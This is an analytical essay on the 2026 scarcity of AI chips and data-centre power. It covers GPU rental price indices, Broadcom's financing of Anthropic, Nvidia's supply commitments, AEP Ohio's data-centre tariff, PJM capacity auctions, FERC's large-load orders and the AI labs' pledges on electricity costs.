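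One day's share prices don't show how much of the fall was due to OpenAI's problems. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each fell 7–8% that morning, even though Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027. Investors were also worried about an interest-rate rise, and Nvidia's quarterly report was late. Some of the demand that OpenAI missed may have gone to Anthropic, which had overtaken it in revenue. That wouldn't help Oracle, which isn't among Anthropic's named suppliers. A supplier can therefore lose money by backing the wrong lab even if it is right about demand for AI.

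### Why strong credit favours large suppliers

Anthropic had no published credit rating when it filed for its share sale in October 2026, but the debt for the June deal got an investment-grade rating, with Broadcom guaranteeing most of it. In effect, Broadcom lends its customer its own credit rating. *Understanding Broadcom's $35 Billion AI Financing and Its Implications for Investors* (Miller, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings kept Broadcom's rating at A- after the deal but called the deal negative for its credit. On $43.5 billion of senior debt, each percentage point off the interest rate saves $435 million a year. A chip designer that can't offer such a guarantee has to make up the difference with a better or cheaper chip.

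Very few suppliers could offer a guarantee this large. Even Broadcom had trouble in October. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, spent nearly two months persuading the banks, which agreed only after he offered higher interest rates and firmer assurances, according to a Wall Street Journal account in ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд*. Moody's warned that several such deals in a short time would increase the risk to Broadcom. AMD, which pays in warrants partly because it has much less cash, couldn't have made promises on this scale. A $43 billion guarantee from a start-up such as Cerebras would be worthless, since no bank would believe the company could honor it.

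Vendor financing can still increase competition among companies that can offer it. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was putting "a massive amount of its balance sheet" to work and that Broadcom had to follow. If Broadcom hadn't, Anthropic would probably have bought fewer TPUs and more of Nvidia's chips. The guarantees help Broadcom challenge Nvidia, but they make it harder for a small supplier to become a third major competitor.

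Broadcom's guarantees make its ability to compete with Nvidia depend on one lab. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could have to pay tens of billions of dollars and would have much less credit left to offer other customers. Nvidia would then face a weaker rival, even if nothing was wrong with Broadcom's chips.

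## Measuring how scarce AI chips are

Broadcom pays nothing on its guarantee of Anthropic's racks as long as used accelerators hold their value, and many gained value in 2026. The H100, a GPU that Nvidia released in 2022, cost more to rent in October 2026 than a year earlier, even though Nvidia had brought out two newer generations. Scarcity also determines how much the contracts affect competition, because a lab that reserved a gigawatt of plentiful chips would not stop anyone else from getting them.

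### Rental prices

One much-quoted figure is that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year. It comes from an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, which credits SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. SemiAnalysis first published its price index that spring in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which reported a 38% rise, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Each month the firm surveys more than 100 cloud companies and customers, takes the middle half of their prices and checks it against real deals, some of which it arranges itself.

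The public price table in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* ends in April 2026 at $2.10–2.70. The midpoint, $2.40, is 41% above October 2025's $1.70, and outsiders can check the rest of the 60% rise only roughly. A 60% rise would bring the price to $2.72, close to the $2.74 that EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports for actual neocloud deals in mid-October. The rise looks steeper because it is measured from October 2025, the lowest point in the table. In the first half of 2023 the one-year price was $2.70–3.40, so $2.72 is still about 11% below the midpoint of that range.

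Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, recorded a smaller rise of 35% between January and October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The H100's rental price rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in early August, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data cited in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Chinese sources thought the 40% figure was too high for their market, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026).

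| H100 price | Period | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-year contract, SemiAnalysis public table | October 2025 to April 2026 | +41% |
| One-year contract, SemiAnalysis figure in Hindustan Times | year to October 2026 | +60% |
| Hourly rent, Silicon Data | January to August 2026 | about +50% |
| Hourly rent, Ornn | January to October 2026 | +35% |
| Rents in China, TrendForce | October 2025 to spring 2026 | +20–30% |

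Part of the spread comes from the dates, because starting or stopping a few weeks later can change the result a lot. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that Ornn's H100 price rose from the middle of the $2 range to over $3 within 30 days. The type of price matters even more. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index that gives the most weight to hyperscalers' prices, and it barely moved, from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026. Cloud companies rarely change their posted prices, and by February they had sold out of H100s for hourly rental, so nobody could rent one at those prices.

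Prices for the newest chips rose faster than the H100's, and some later fell. Ornn's price for the B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, rose 120% between January and October. But SemiAnalysis reported on 4 December that contract prices for the B300 and GB300, later versions of Blackwell, had fallen 10% in November. For most contracts that was the first monthly fall on record, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗* (2026). IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026) reported on 26 November that SpaceX had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to $10–12.

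In 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%* (2026), Elon Musk replies that rents are still rising steeply for large clusters with fast connections and falling only for those under about 5,000 GPUs that don't need such connections. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX rents out very large clusters. Prices for the last week of November did split, but by chip model. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the older H100 and H200 rose along with the B200, while the B300 fell.

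### Why an old chip should get cheaper

A newer accelerator does more work per hour, so an old one can normally find renters only if its price falls. If the new chip does a job k times as fast, nobody who can get one should pay more for the old chip than this:

Highest sensible rent for the old chip = rent for the new chip ÷ k

On 7 September Ornn put the rental price of an H100 at $3.28 an hour and a B200 at $6.75, or 2.06 times as much. Anyone whose work ran more than 2.06 times as fast on a B200 would have saved money by switching. For the largest models, SemiAnalysis estimated in May that Blackwell chips such as the B200 produced 30 times as much output per second as the previous generation had a year earlier. Some of that gain came from better software, but even a small part of it would outweigh the difference in price. The most likely reason people still rented H100s at $3.28 is that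 they couldn't rent B200s in the amount or for the period they wanted.

This isn't the only possible explanation. SemiAnalysis notes that H100s are still the best value for some training work, and those buyers would choose them even if newer chips were plentiful. Old servers can also become more expensive because new ones cost more, though the recent increase in new server costs came from a shortage too, of memory rather than GPUs. Memory prices jumped in January 2026, and server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, so some cloud companies delayed or dropped new clusters.

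Customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier, some until 2028, although until late 2025 most of the industry had expected H100 rents to drop as Blackwell arrived. Even the A100, which is six years old and at the end of its usual accounting life, cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January. Rising demand alone can't explain this, because in most industries a higher price brings more supply. Extra chip supply takes a year or longer to arrive, and in the meantime the price has to rise until some buyers give up.

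### How long buyers wait

Blackwell GPUs ordered in spring 2026 arrived in June or July, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to start before August or September. According to a research note relayed in 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a buyer of 1,000 GPUs had to wait 12 to 15 months, until the second quarter of 2027. The report appeared in late June, when that quarter was at most a year away, so the note was probably a few months old. CoreWeave's finance chief told investors early in the year that the company had "largely sold out" its 2026 capacity, according to Spheron's *CoreWeave GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), though Spheron competes with CoreWeave.

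By December, a customer could reserve 20,000 GB300s starting in February 2027 and negotiate the price. That is a wait of about two months for a cluster 20 times as large. The two waits aren't fully comparable because renting is quicker than buying, but this is still a real improvement.

Failing to get chips after offering more than the going rate is stronger evidence of a shortage than a long wait. In China, where US export controls limit supply, annual leases in the east of the country cost 87,000 yuan a month per H100 server on 21 September, according to SMM's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*. A customer who offered 100,000 yuan for a shorter rental couldn't find one.

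### What Nvidia has ordered in advance

Nvidia's supply commitments, its promises to buy parts and factory capacity, rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion on 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia kept 74.8% of its $115.8 billion quarterly revenue as gross profit, so the products it sold cost about $29 billion to make. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than three years of production costs.

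Nvidia expects to use $69 billion of the commitments by late January 2027 and $203 billion the following year, about 1.7 times its current yearly cost of production. It attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory purchases. According to an August Tom's Hardware headline, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*, memory made up more than half of the $279 billion total at the time.

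These orders show that Nvidia expects a shortage, and they can also create one for its competitors. About 70% of the $390 billion is due by January 2028, too soon for factories not yet under construction to supply much of it. Until then, each extra wafer Nvidia gets leaves one fewer for AMD, Google or phone makers.

### Packaging

TSMC doesn't publish how it divides its advanced packaging among customers, so the available figures are analysts' estimates. In mid-2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would take about 60% of the 2026 supply of CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging process for accelerators, or 595,000 of roughly a million wafers. Broadcom would take 15% and AMD 11%, leaving about 14% for all other chip designers combined. The forecast came before most of Anthropic's contracts and before OpenAI's and Meta's deals with AMD, so AMD's and Broadcom's shares may well have changed.

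Nvidia is also paying other companies to expand. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) lists agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and billions more with SPIL, another packaging company. At Kinsus, which makes the small boards under packaged chips, the capacity set aside for Nvidia will grow to more than 3.5 times its present size. These deals add capacity, unlike an order for memory from an existing plant. Whether a start-up can use any of it depends on how much Nvidia has reserved, and only the Kinsus figure gives any indication of that.

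### Memory

Memory makers sell high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at least a year ahead. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already claimed all its 2026 memory output, and Micron said that December that it had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM. Suppliers and customers negotiate HBM prices in private, so the effect of this demand is easier to see in the price of ordinary DRAM, which comes from the same factories. Micron estimates that HBM uses about three times as much silicon wafer as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, so a factory that switches to HBM makes less memory in total.

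In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for DDR5, the DRAM in most servers, were heading for five times their level of a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis. The research firm TrendForce, as quoted by Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for computing power, forecast that server DRAM prices would rise another 13–18% in the third quarter and keep rising through the second half of 2027.

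SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. The company knows its order book and construction plans, but it also benefits if customers believe the forecast, because customers who fear a shortage sign long agreements at high prices. Nvidia's commitments give only limited support for a shortage that long. They include $92 billion for the year after next and about $26 billion for all later years combined, though companies often add commitments for distant years as those years approach.

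Memory makers used to reset DRAM prices every month or quarter. Under a long-term agreement, the buyer commits to buy a set amount over several years, often prepaying part of the price, and the maker reserves that output. The price can be fixed or can follow the market between a floor and a ceiling. With a floor of $8 a unit and a ceiling of $15, the buyer pays $15 if the market price rises to $20. If it falls to $5, the buyer pays $8, and the maker still earns enough to repay the loan on its new factory.

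The floor makes it safer for a memory company to build more, which eventually helps every buyer. Until then, the agreements help only the customers that signed them. A small cloud company that buys memory as needed pays $20 and competes for whatever output remains.

### What smaller buyers have to sign

Early in the AI boom, a start-up could rent a cluster from Amazon without a multi-year commitment or a large advance payment. Cloud companies now often require a commitment of several years and as much as 30% up front, and some ask start-ups for a guarantor, Hindustan Times reported. SemiAnalysis found that some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. When the firm looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in the spring, half the providers it asked had none left.

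The longer terms can cost a small buyer much more than the higher price does. A start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for two months and couldn't find a suitable contract. At $2.35 an hour, the choice would look like this:

- two months: 120 GPUs × 1,460 hours × $2.35 ≈ $412,000
- three years: 120 GPUs × 26,280 hours × $2.35 ≈ $7.4 million, with 30% up front ≈ $2.2 million

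Before it could begin, the start-up would have to pay more than five times the cost of the compute it needed. Y Combinator set up a shared cluster for its companies in July, and other investors now reserve chips for their start-ups or guarantee the contracts. A start-up without such an investor may turn to a provider with poor security or accept a promise of future capacity. The AI company Arcee accepted such a promise, and lost both the capacity and the accompanying funding when its partner's data centre was late.

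Smaller cloud companies have trouble borrowing to buy GPUs. *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market*, an article from a lender to GPU owners, reports that lenders want more income relative to the loan, and sometimes insurance or customers with take-or-pay contracts, and that experienced borrowers get the best terms. A smaller company can avoid these demands if a hyperscaler signs the contract, resells the compute to an AI lab and keeps part of the revenue.

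Universities probably have even more difficulty, although news reports on the 2026 shortage focus on start-ups. A research grant usually covers a fixed budget for a few years, so universities can't easily use one to sign a lease that outlasts the project.

### Used, resold or left idle

A chip shortage and very large contracts can coincide without one causing the other. If a lab reserves 100,000 GPUs and keeps them busy, the contract reallocates supply, and the chips do the same amount of work as if ten other companies had rented them. If the lab leaves them off, the contract withholds supply, and everyone else pays more for the remaining chips.

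Supply withheld = delivered capacity under contract − capacity the buyer uses − capacity it resells

A lab that used 90,000 of its 100,000 GPUs and sublet 6,000 would be withholding the remaining 4,000, or 4% of its GPUs. Only delivered capacity counts, because a lab can't leave a chip idle before receiving it.

No lab publishes the share of its chips in use, but indirect evidence suggests that the biggest buyers use most of what they have. Anthropic limited free use of its products for lack of compute and paid extra for short-term capacity, which would make little sense for a company with idle chips. Its compute chief, Tom Brown, said in September that computing power was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress", according to The Indian Express. Google's researchers argue over the company's own chips. The Hindustan Times reported that Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7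 billion to bring back, left for OpenAI shortly after Google moved some of his team's compute to another project.

Leaving 10,000 H100s idle would also cost their holder about $240 million a year in lost rent, at $2.74 an hour per chip, and in a shortage the holder could easily rent them out. Withholding them pays only if it hurts a rival by more than that, or if the contract forbids subletting. Such a ban is therefore one of the first terms a competition authority should look for.

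High utilisation, however, is weak evidence that chips are going to the buyers who value them most. Under a take-or-pay contract, a lab owes the money whether or not it uses the chips, so running one more experiment costs it almost nothing. It may fill its chips with work that it wouldn't have paid for at the market price, while a start-up that would have paid more goes without. Outsiders can't detect this from utilisation figures alone, because they would also need to know whether the lab could easily have resold the time and chose not to.

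There is some evidence that smaller buyers withhold capacity. Some companies sign for more than they need as insurance, and customers who had hourly capacity in early 2026 refused to give it up even after prices rose. Some start-ups have resold capacity left over when the demand they expected never came, and SemiAnalysis found renters subletting parts of their clusters. Reselling puts the chips back to use, though they may have sat idle first. Nobody has measured how much capacity smaller buyers withhold in total, but it is unlikely to explain the shortage because the large labs hold far more chips.

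Contracts have had a clearer effect on the market for rentals of less than three years. For most of 2026, nearly all new chips went into contracts of around five years, mostly for large labs and hyperscalers, and short-term trading almost stopped. Labs also renewed the contracts on their old H100 clusters, so those chips didn't return to the market either. Prices fell in November, when other supply became available. 华尔街见闻 reports that Nvidia is helping several smaller cloud companies open more than 600 megawatts, mostly for leases of one to three years, and that new US export rules have freed about 300 megawatts that overseas customers had rented. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts, some of it for short-term rental.

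SemiAnalysis said the fall didn't reflect weaker demand. If so, the locked-up supply had been keeping short-term prices high, and labs with long contracts were largely protected from the increase. The firm earns money from this market, so its opinion isn't neutral. Its head, Dylan Patel, also expects the largest buyers to pull further ahead. In Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that the two labs earn more from each chip and can therefore outbid everyone else. Such reallocation could leave smaller rivals just as short of compute as withholding would.

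Supply can also return when a large contract ends. Anthropic reportedly won't renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, though Musk expects it to keep renting from the company. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX is already offering these chips to other customers for early 2027 at around $5 an hour. That is below the $6.53 in Ornn's latest transactions but still above the $4.56 that an H200 cost in September. At the same time, Musk is looking for GB300s to rent immediately for SpaceX's own Grok models, so the company is short of the newest chips even though it has spare H200s.

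## Measuring how scarce data-centre power is

SpaceX can offer its spare H200s to new customers quickly because the chips already sit in a building with electricity. By contrast, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in November 2025 that Microsoft could end up with chips it couldn't plug in. The rental price of an H100 is a rough measure of chip scarcity, but power has no equivalent. Electricity costs little compared with the chips it powers. The scarce resource is the right to draw hundreds of megawatts in a particular place by a particular year, which developers can reserve at several stages.

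| Reservation | What the buyer gets | Cost of walking away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place in an interconnection queue | a study of whether the grid can serve the site | a study fee |
| Utility contract | the right to draw a set number of megawatts | years of minimum payments |
| Power purchase agreement | a power plant's output, often for 10 to 20 years | depends on the contract |
| Turbine order or slot reservation | a delivery date | a deposit, or more once the order is firm |
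| Lease of a connected site | land or a building with a working connection | rent, sometimes for 20 years |

### Places in the queue

A data centre and the power plant it needs can wait in separate queues for a grid connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 gigawatts of proposed plants and batteries in US power-plant queues at the end of 2024. Developers abandon most such projects. Of the capacity that joined a queue between 2000 and 2019, only 13% was running by the end of 2024.

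Queues for large users are newer, and nobody has a comparable completion rate for them. ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, had requests for about 226 gigawatts in November 2025, up from 63 gigawatts a year earlier. Its peak demand in August 2023 was 85.5 gigawatts, so most of the projects behind those requests can't be built soon.

The queues are so long partly because joining one costs very little. AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, charges $100,000 to study a request of 100 megawatts or more, according to its *Data Center Tariff* page. A developer planning a site worth billions can afford to apply in several places and build in only one.

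Central Ohio gives the best indication of how much proposed data-centre demand is real. News From The States reported testimony that AEP Ohio had signed agreements to connect 4,000 megawatts of data centres by 2030, equal to the area's entire peak demand in 2023. Developers had proposed another 30,000 megawatts, so the signed projects were about an eighth of the total. When the utility introduced stricter terms in 2025, it gave developers 45 days to request and pay for a formal study, according to a letter to customers (AEP Ohio, 2025). About 13,000 of the 30,000 megawatts stayed in the queue. For this one utility, the share likely to be built is between an eighth and two fifths.

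A 2025 Texas law requires a study fee of at least $100,000 for grid-connection requests of 75 megawatts or more and makes applicants disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. The state paused approvals in August 2026. If it honours earlier approvals, a lab that leases an approved site keeps its place, and a newcomer can buy a place only from someone who already has one.

### What a customer owes for power it doesn't use

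In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator ordered AEP Ohio to write a separate tariff for data centres, adopting a settlement that the state's consumer advocate had joined, according to the regulator's announcement (PUCO, 2025). Data centres above 25 megawatts must pay each month for at least 85% of their contracted capacity, up from 65% under the previous terms, according to the law firm Vorys.

Suppose a data centre reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50, and the charge for the wires is $10 a month for each kilowatt of demand. The data centre pays separately for the electricity it consumes.

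- charge for the 50 megawatts it uses: 50,000 kW × $10 × 12 = $6.0 million a year
- charge at the old 65% minimum: 65,000 kW × $10 × 12 = $7.8 million a year
- charge at the new 85% minimum: 85,000 kW × $10 × 12 = $10.2 million a year

A customer that always uses half of its contract capacity pays 1.7 times the charge for the capacity it uses. The contract lasts for a ramp-up period of up to four years plus eight more years. During the ramp-up, contract capacity can start at 50% of its final level and must rise to at least 65%, 80% and then 90%. With the slowest ramp-up, this customer would pay about $111 million over the 12 years, against $65 million for the capacity it used.

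Leaving early costs three years of minimum charges, or $30.6 million here, and customers can't always use that option. Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, proposed a harsher rule, according to EPRI (2025), a power-industry research institute. A customer that left a 14-year contract early would owe the minimum charges for the whole remaining term, and customers would also pay for at least 60% of their reserved generation. With eight years left, a customer with the same $10.2 million a year in wires charges would owe $81.6 million for wires alone.

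These terms work well against developers who reserve power on speculation, but I doubt they would stop a frontier lab from reserving more than it needs. In the example, 50 idle megawatts add $4.2 million a year to the bill, or $84,000 per megawatt. Filling a megawatt with computing equipment costs about $8.5 million a year in Epoch AI's model, about 100 times as much, so the penalty is cheap insurance against running short of power.

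The collateral rules also favour large companies. A customer has to post more security unless it is rated at least A- by S&P and A3 by Moody's and holds cash worth more than ten times the collateral. Broadcom's S&P rating just meets the minimum. Anthropic has no published rating, so it would have to post more.

The tariff has critics on two sides. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that it will drive investment to other states. Ohio's data centres use about 600 megawatts now, and the think tank estimates from signed agreements that they could need up to 3.7 gigawatts by 2030, so the tariff evidently hasn't driven away all the planned demand. Manufacturers worry instead that AEP will profit while other customers still pay. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) points out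 that AEP attributed part of its rising revenue to contract minimums. That extra revenue is compatible with protecting households only if the regulator later uses it to lower other customers' rates.

### Buying a power plant's output

A company can also sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract for some or all of a plant's output. So far the hyperscalers have signed the largest ones. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a closed reactor of about 835 megawatts at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which lets the owner, Constellation, restart it. In 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 megawatts through 2042 from Talen's Susquehanna plant, which has run since the 1980s.

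Microsoft's contract returns a plant to the grid, but Amazon's mostly changes who gets the output of an existing one. Meta's 20-year contract for 1,121 megawatts from the Clinton reactor in Illinois falls between the two. The plant's capacity will grow by only 30 megawatts, but a state subsidy was about to run out, and the reactor might have closed without a buyer for its power.

Some data centres connect directly to a neighbouring power plant. This can reduce transmission charges if the grid operator counts only what the site draws after subtracting its own generation, although the site still depends on the grid when the plant breaks down. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told PJM, the largest US grid operator, to offer new services to such sites that agree to limit what they take from the grid. FERC largely upheld that decision in June 2026, according to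 the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). PJM now proposes to let a customer subtract no more than 50 megawatts of its own generation, with some exemptions, which would remove most of the saving for a gigawatt campus.

### Turbines and connected sites

GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, ended 2025 with about 83 gigawatts on order or reserved. That was a little over four years of production at the rate of 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in 2026, and the company had said it was sold out through 2028. Around half of the 83 gigawatts were slot reservations, in which a customer pays a deposit to hold a place on the production line. Some of these customers may never order, just as some projects in an interconnection queue are never built.

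Gas-turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously. GE Vernova plans to make 24 gigawatts a year by 2028, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries said in 2025 that it would double its production within two years. A gas plant now costs a little over $2 billion per gigawatt, compared with $30–50 billion for the data centre it would supply. A lab or its landlord can therefore pay far more for early delivery than a utility that must justify the price to a regulator.

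A developer that needs power quickly can lease a site that already has a power connection. In November 2025, the bitcoin miner Cipher Mining leased 300 megawatts to Amazon for 15 years for about $5.5 billion, or $1.2 million per megawatt a year. TeraWulf's Kentucky lease is another example.

Some customers agree to pay before they have a lease. Fermi, the Texas developer whose lease with TensorWave for up to 650 megawatts lapsed, has since found an unnamed hyperscaler as a potential tenant for 600 megawatts. ServerNews reports that this customer agreed to pay $200 million in advance (about $333,000 per megawatt), partly to bring electricity to the site, because it needs the power on schedule. It could still decide not to rent the campus.

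### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. In PJM's capacity auctions, power plants sell a commitment to be available when demand is highest. Utilities and other retail suppliers pay for that commitment on top of the electricity itself. The prices below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

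| Year from June | Price per megawatt-day | Total | Simulated price without a cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2bn | – |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7bn | – |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1bn | $388.57 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4bn | $529.80 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4bn | $554.72 |

The last three auction prices equal a cap that PJM agreed with the states and FERC, so they no longer measure scarcity. The size of the shortfall is a better guide. In the July 2026 auction, for the year from June 2028, PJM bought 99% of the capacity on offer and still fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs to keep blackouts to one event in ten years. New plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied only 525 megawatts. The auction also failed PJM's test for market power, which in effect checks whether the region could do without a few of its biggest sellers, so PJM limited what existing plants could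 charge.

To fill the gap, PJM proposed a one-time "backstop" purchase of new capacity, with commitments of up to 15 years and an average price capped at $555 per megawatt-day. Buying 6,831 megawatts at that ceiling would cost about $1.4 billion a year. FERC accepted most of the plan on 29 September but suspended it for five months, mainly over who should pay, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). PJM filed an amended version a month later and hopes to open bidding in March 2027.

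By then the shortage may look much smaller. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at Jefferies estimate PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large users. If so, more than 90% of the shortfall came from data centres and factories that utilities no longer expect by 2028.

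Demand that drops out of the 2028 forecast may still be real, since a site that slips to 2030 drops out too. Utilities also now have a reason to leave out doubtful projects, because under the amended plan described by PJM (2026), each area pays according to the growth in large users that its utilities report as firm. The longer-term forecasts remain very high. In August PJM said that data-centre demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026). Anyone using such a number should ask how many of the projects behind it have signed a contract like AEP Ohio's.

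### What FERC ordered in June 2026

FERC regulates high-voltage transmission between states, while the states regulate retail service and decide where data centres can go. On 18 June 2026, FERC issued "show cause" orders requiring the six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) lists FERC's concerns, including slow and unclear studies and the risk that other customers would pay for upgrades built for a data centre. The orders did not themselves change any tariff, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. They did not cover ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, because its grid is largely outside FERC's authority.

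The operators had 60 days to answer and could ask for up to 90 more. A related PJM plan would have let it cut off large users that hadn't brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan on 9 October because it intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Most of the answers to the June orders arrived on 16 November.

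| Grid operator | Main proposals for large users |
| --- | --- |
| PJM | one 12-month study for users and power plants together; earlier connection for users that can cut demand within five minutes |
| SPP (central states) | a limit on how much other customers pay for each connection; cheaper service that stops when power prices rise |
| MISO (Midwest and South) | standard contracts to recover upgrade costs; a public dashboard |
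| NYISO (New York) | firm, interruptible and zero-withdrawal service for users of 50 megawatts or more |
| CAISO (California) | local utilities stay in charge; interim flexible connections |
| ISO-NE (New England) | users that want firm service must bring new supply; exit fees |

Under SPP's limit, for example, its other customers would pay at most $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million per connection, whichever is less, toward the cost of upgrades. A one-gigawatt campus that needed $400 million of upgrades would have to pay $375 million itself, over up to 40 years.

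None of these proposals will relieve the shortage soon, and FERC still has to approve them. PJM expects the first application window for its faster study to open in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The first results would come around the end of 2028, and construction would follow. By then the labs expect to be using much of the capacity they have already signed for.

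### Whether the labs' contracts take power from others

PJM's simulation of its July auction without the price cap is close to a direct test of how scarce power is. In the simulation, buyers paid another $13.3 billion and received only 77 megawatts more. PJM warns that sellers might have made different offers without the cap, so the figures aren't exact. Still, the result suggests that higher prices can barely increase the supply of power two years before delivery. A data centre that connects within those two years uses capacity that would otherwise have been other customers' reserve.

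The labs can also bear the higher price far more easily than other users. At $325 per megawatt-day, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $119 million a year, or 1.4% of the $8.5 billion annual cost in Epoch AI's model. The uncapped price would raise that share to 2.4%. The monthly capacity charge for a factory that uses 10 megawatts will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028, according to an energy executive quoted by Utility Dive. That is an extra $768,000 a year.

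In the longer run, the contracts can pay for new plants. In June 2026 PJM began matching large users with power suppliers for contracts that often run for ten years or more. Plants in the backstop purchase would have until the year beginning June 2032 to start up. A lab's promise to pay for 15 years helps a developer borrow to build a power plant, much as it does for a data centre, but the developer still has to find turbines and wait for a grid connection.

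Electron Economics (2026), an analyst's blog, argues that PJM's backstop procurement will let the strongest companies contract privately for new supply and leave everyone else to pay for the rest. PJM does subtract signed contracts for new supply from what it buys centrally, to avoid buying twice for the same demand, according to its *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026). The argument is weaker against PJM's amended plan than against the original, because the amended plan charges areas by their growth in large users, which should leave less of the bill with areas that have few data centres. A small data-centre company in a fast-growing area could still pay the backstop price because it lacked the credit to sign its own contract.

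### Household bills

Household bills in PJM's area have risen, and capacity prices are one of the clearest causes. Many Ohio customers' supply prices rose by 10% to 35% in June 2025, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). The capacity price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 that month. PJM's annual capacity payments increase by $14.2 billion between 2024 and 2028, or about $212 for each person in the region. Businesses pay a large part of this, and some suppliers have contracts or their own plants that protect them from the auction price.

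Data centres caused a large part of the increase, but not all of it. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $23.1 billion, or about 49%, of the cost of the three auctions up to December 2025 to existing and expected data centres. From 2025, PJM also changed how it accounts for the reliability of power plants, which reduced the amount of supply it counted. The monitor's estimate covers all data centres, and nobody has calculated how much of it comes from Anthropic's or OpenAI's contracts.

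Households in different PJM states can pay different amounts for the same shortage. The energy blogger mestes (2026) explains that utilities have considerable freedom to divide wholesale costs among homes, shops and factories, and that state regulators can change the division. The July auction will affect bills only from June 2028.

### The labs' promises to pay

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to protect other electricity customers from higher costs. In February 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring new generation online, use less power at peak times and pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. Where new generation isn't available, it will estimate how much its demand raises prices and cover the increase. In November OpenAI repeated a January promise to pay for its electricity and grid upgrades (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy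 recommendations*). It added financial guarantees in case it delays or cancels a project, and asked lawmakers to make developers cover their electricity costs. The announcement came two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed limits on data-centre construction.

Anthropic's promise to cover price effects matters because a data centre can raise other customers' bills even if it pays its own in full. In a year when PJM's capacity price was below the cap, if a new one-gigawatt data centre raised that price by $10 per megawatt-day, it would pay about $3.7 million of the increase (1,000 × $10 × 365). Buyers of the other 137,000 megawatts would pay an extra $500 million. OpenAI's pledge, as reported, would not cover that $500 million.

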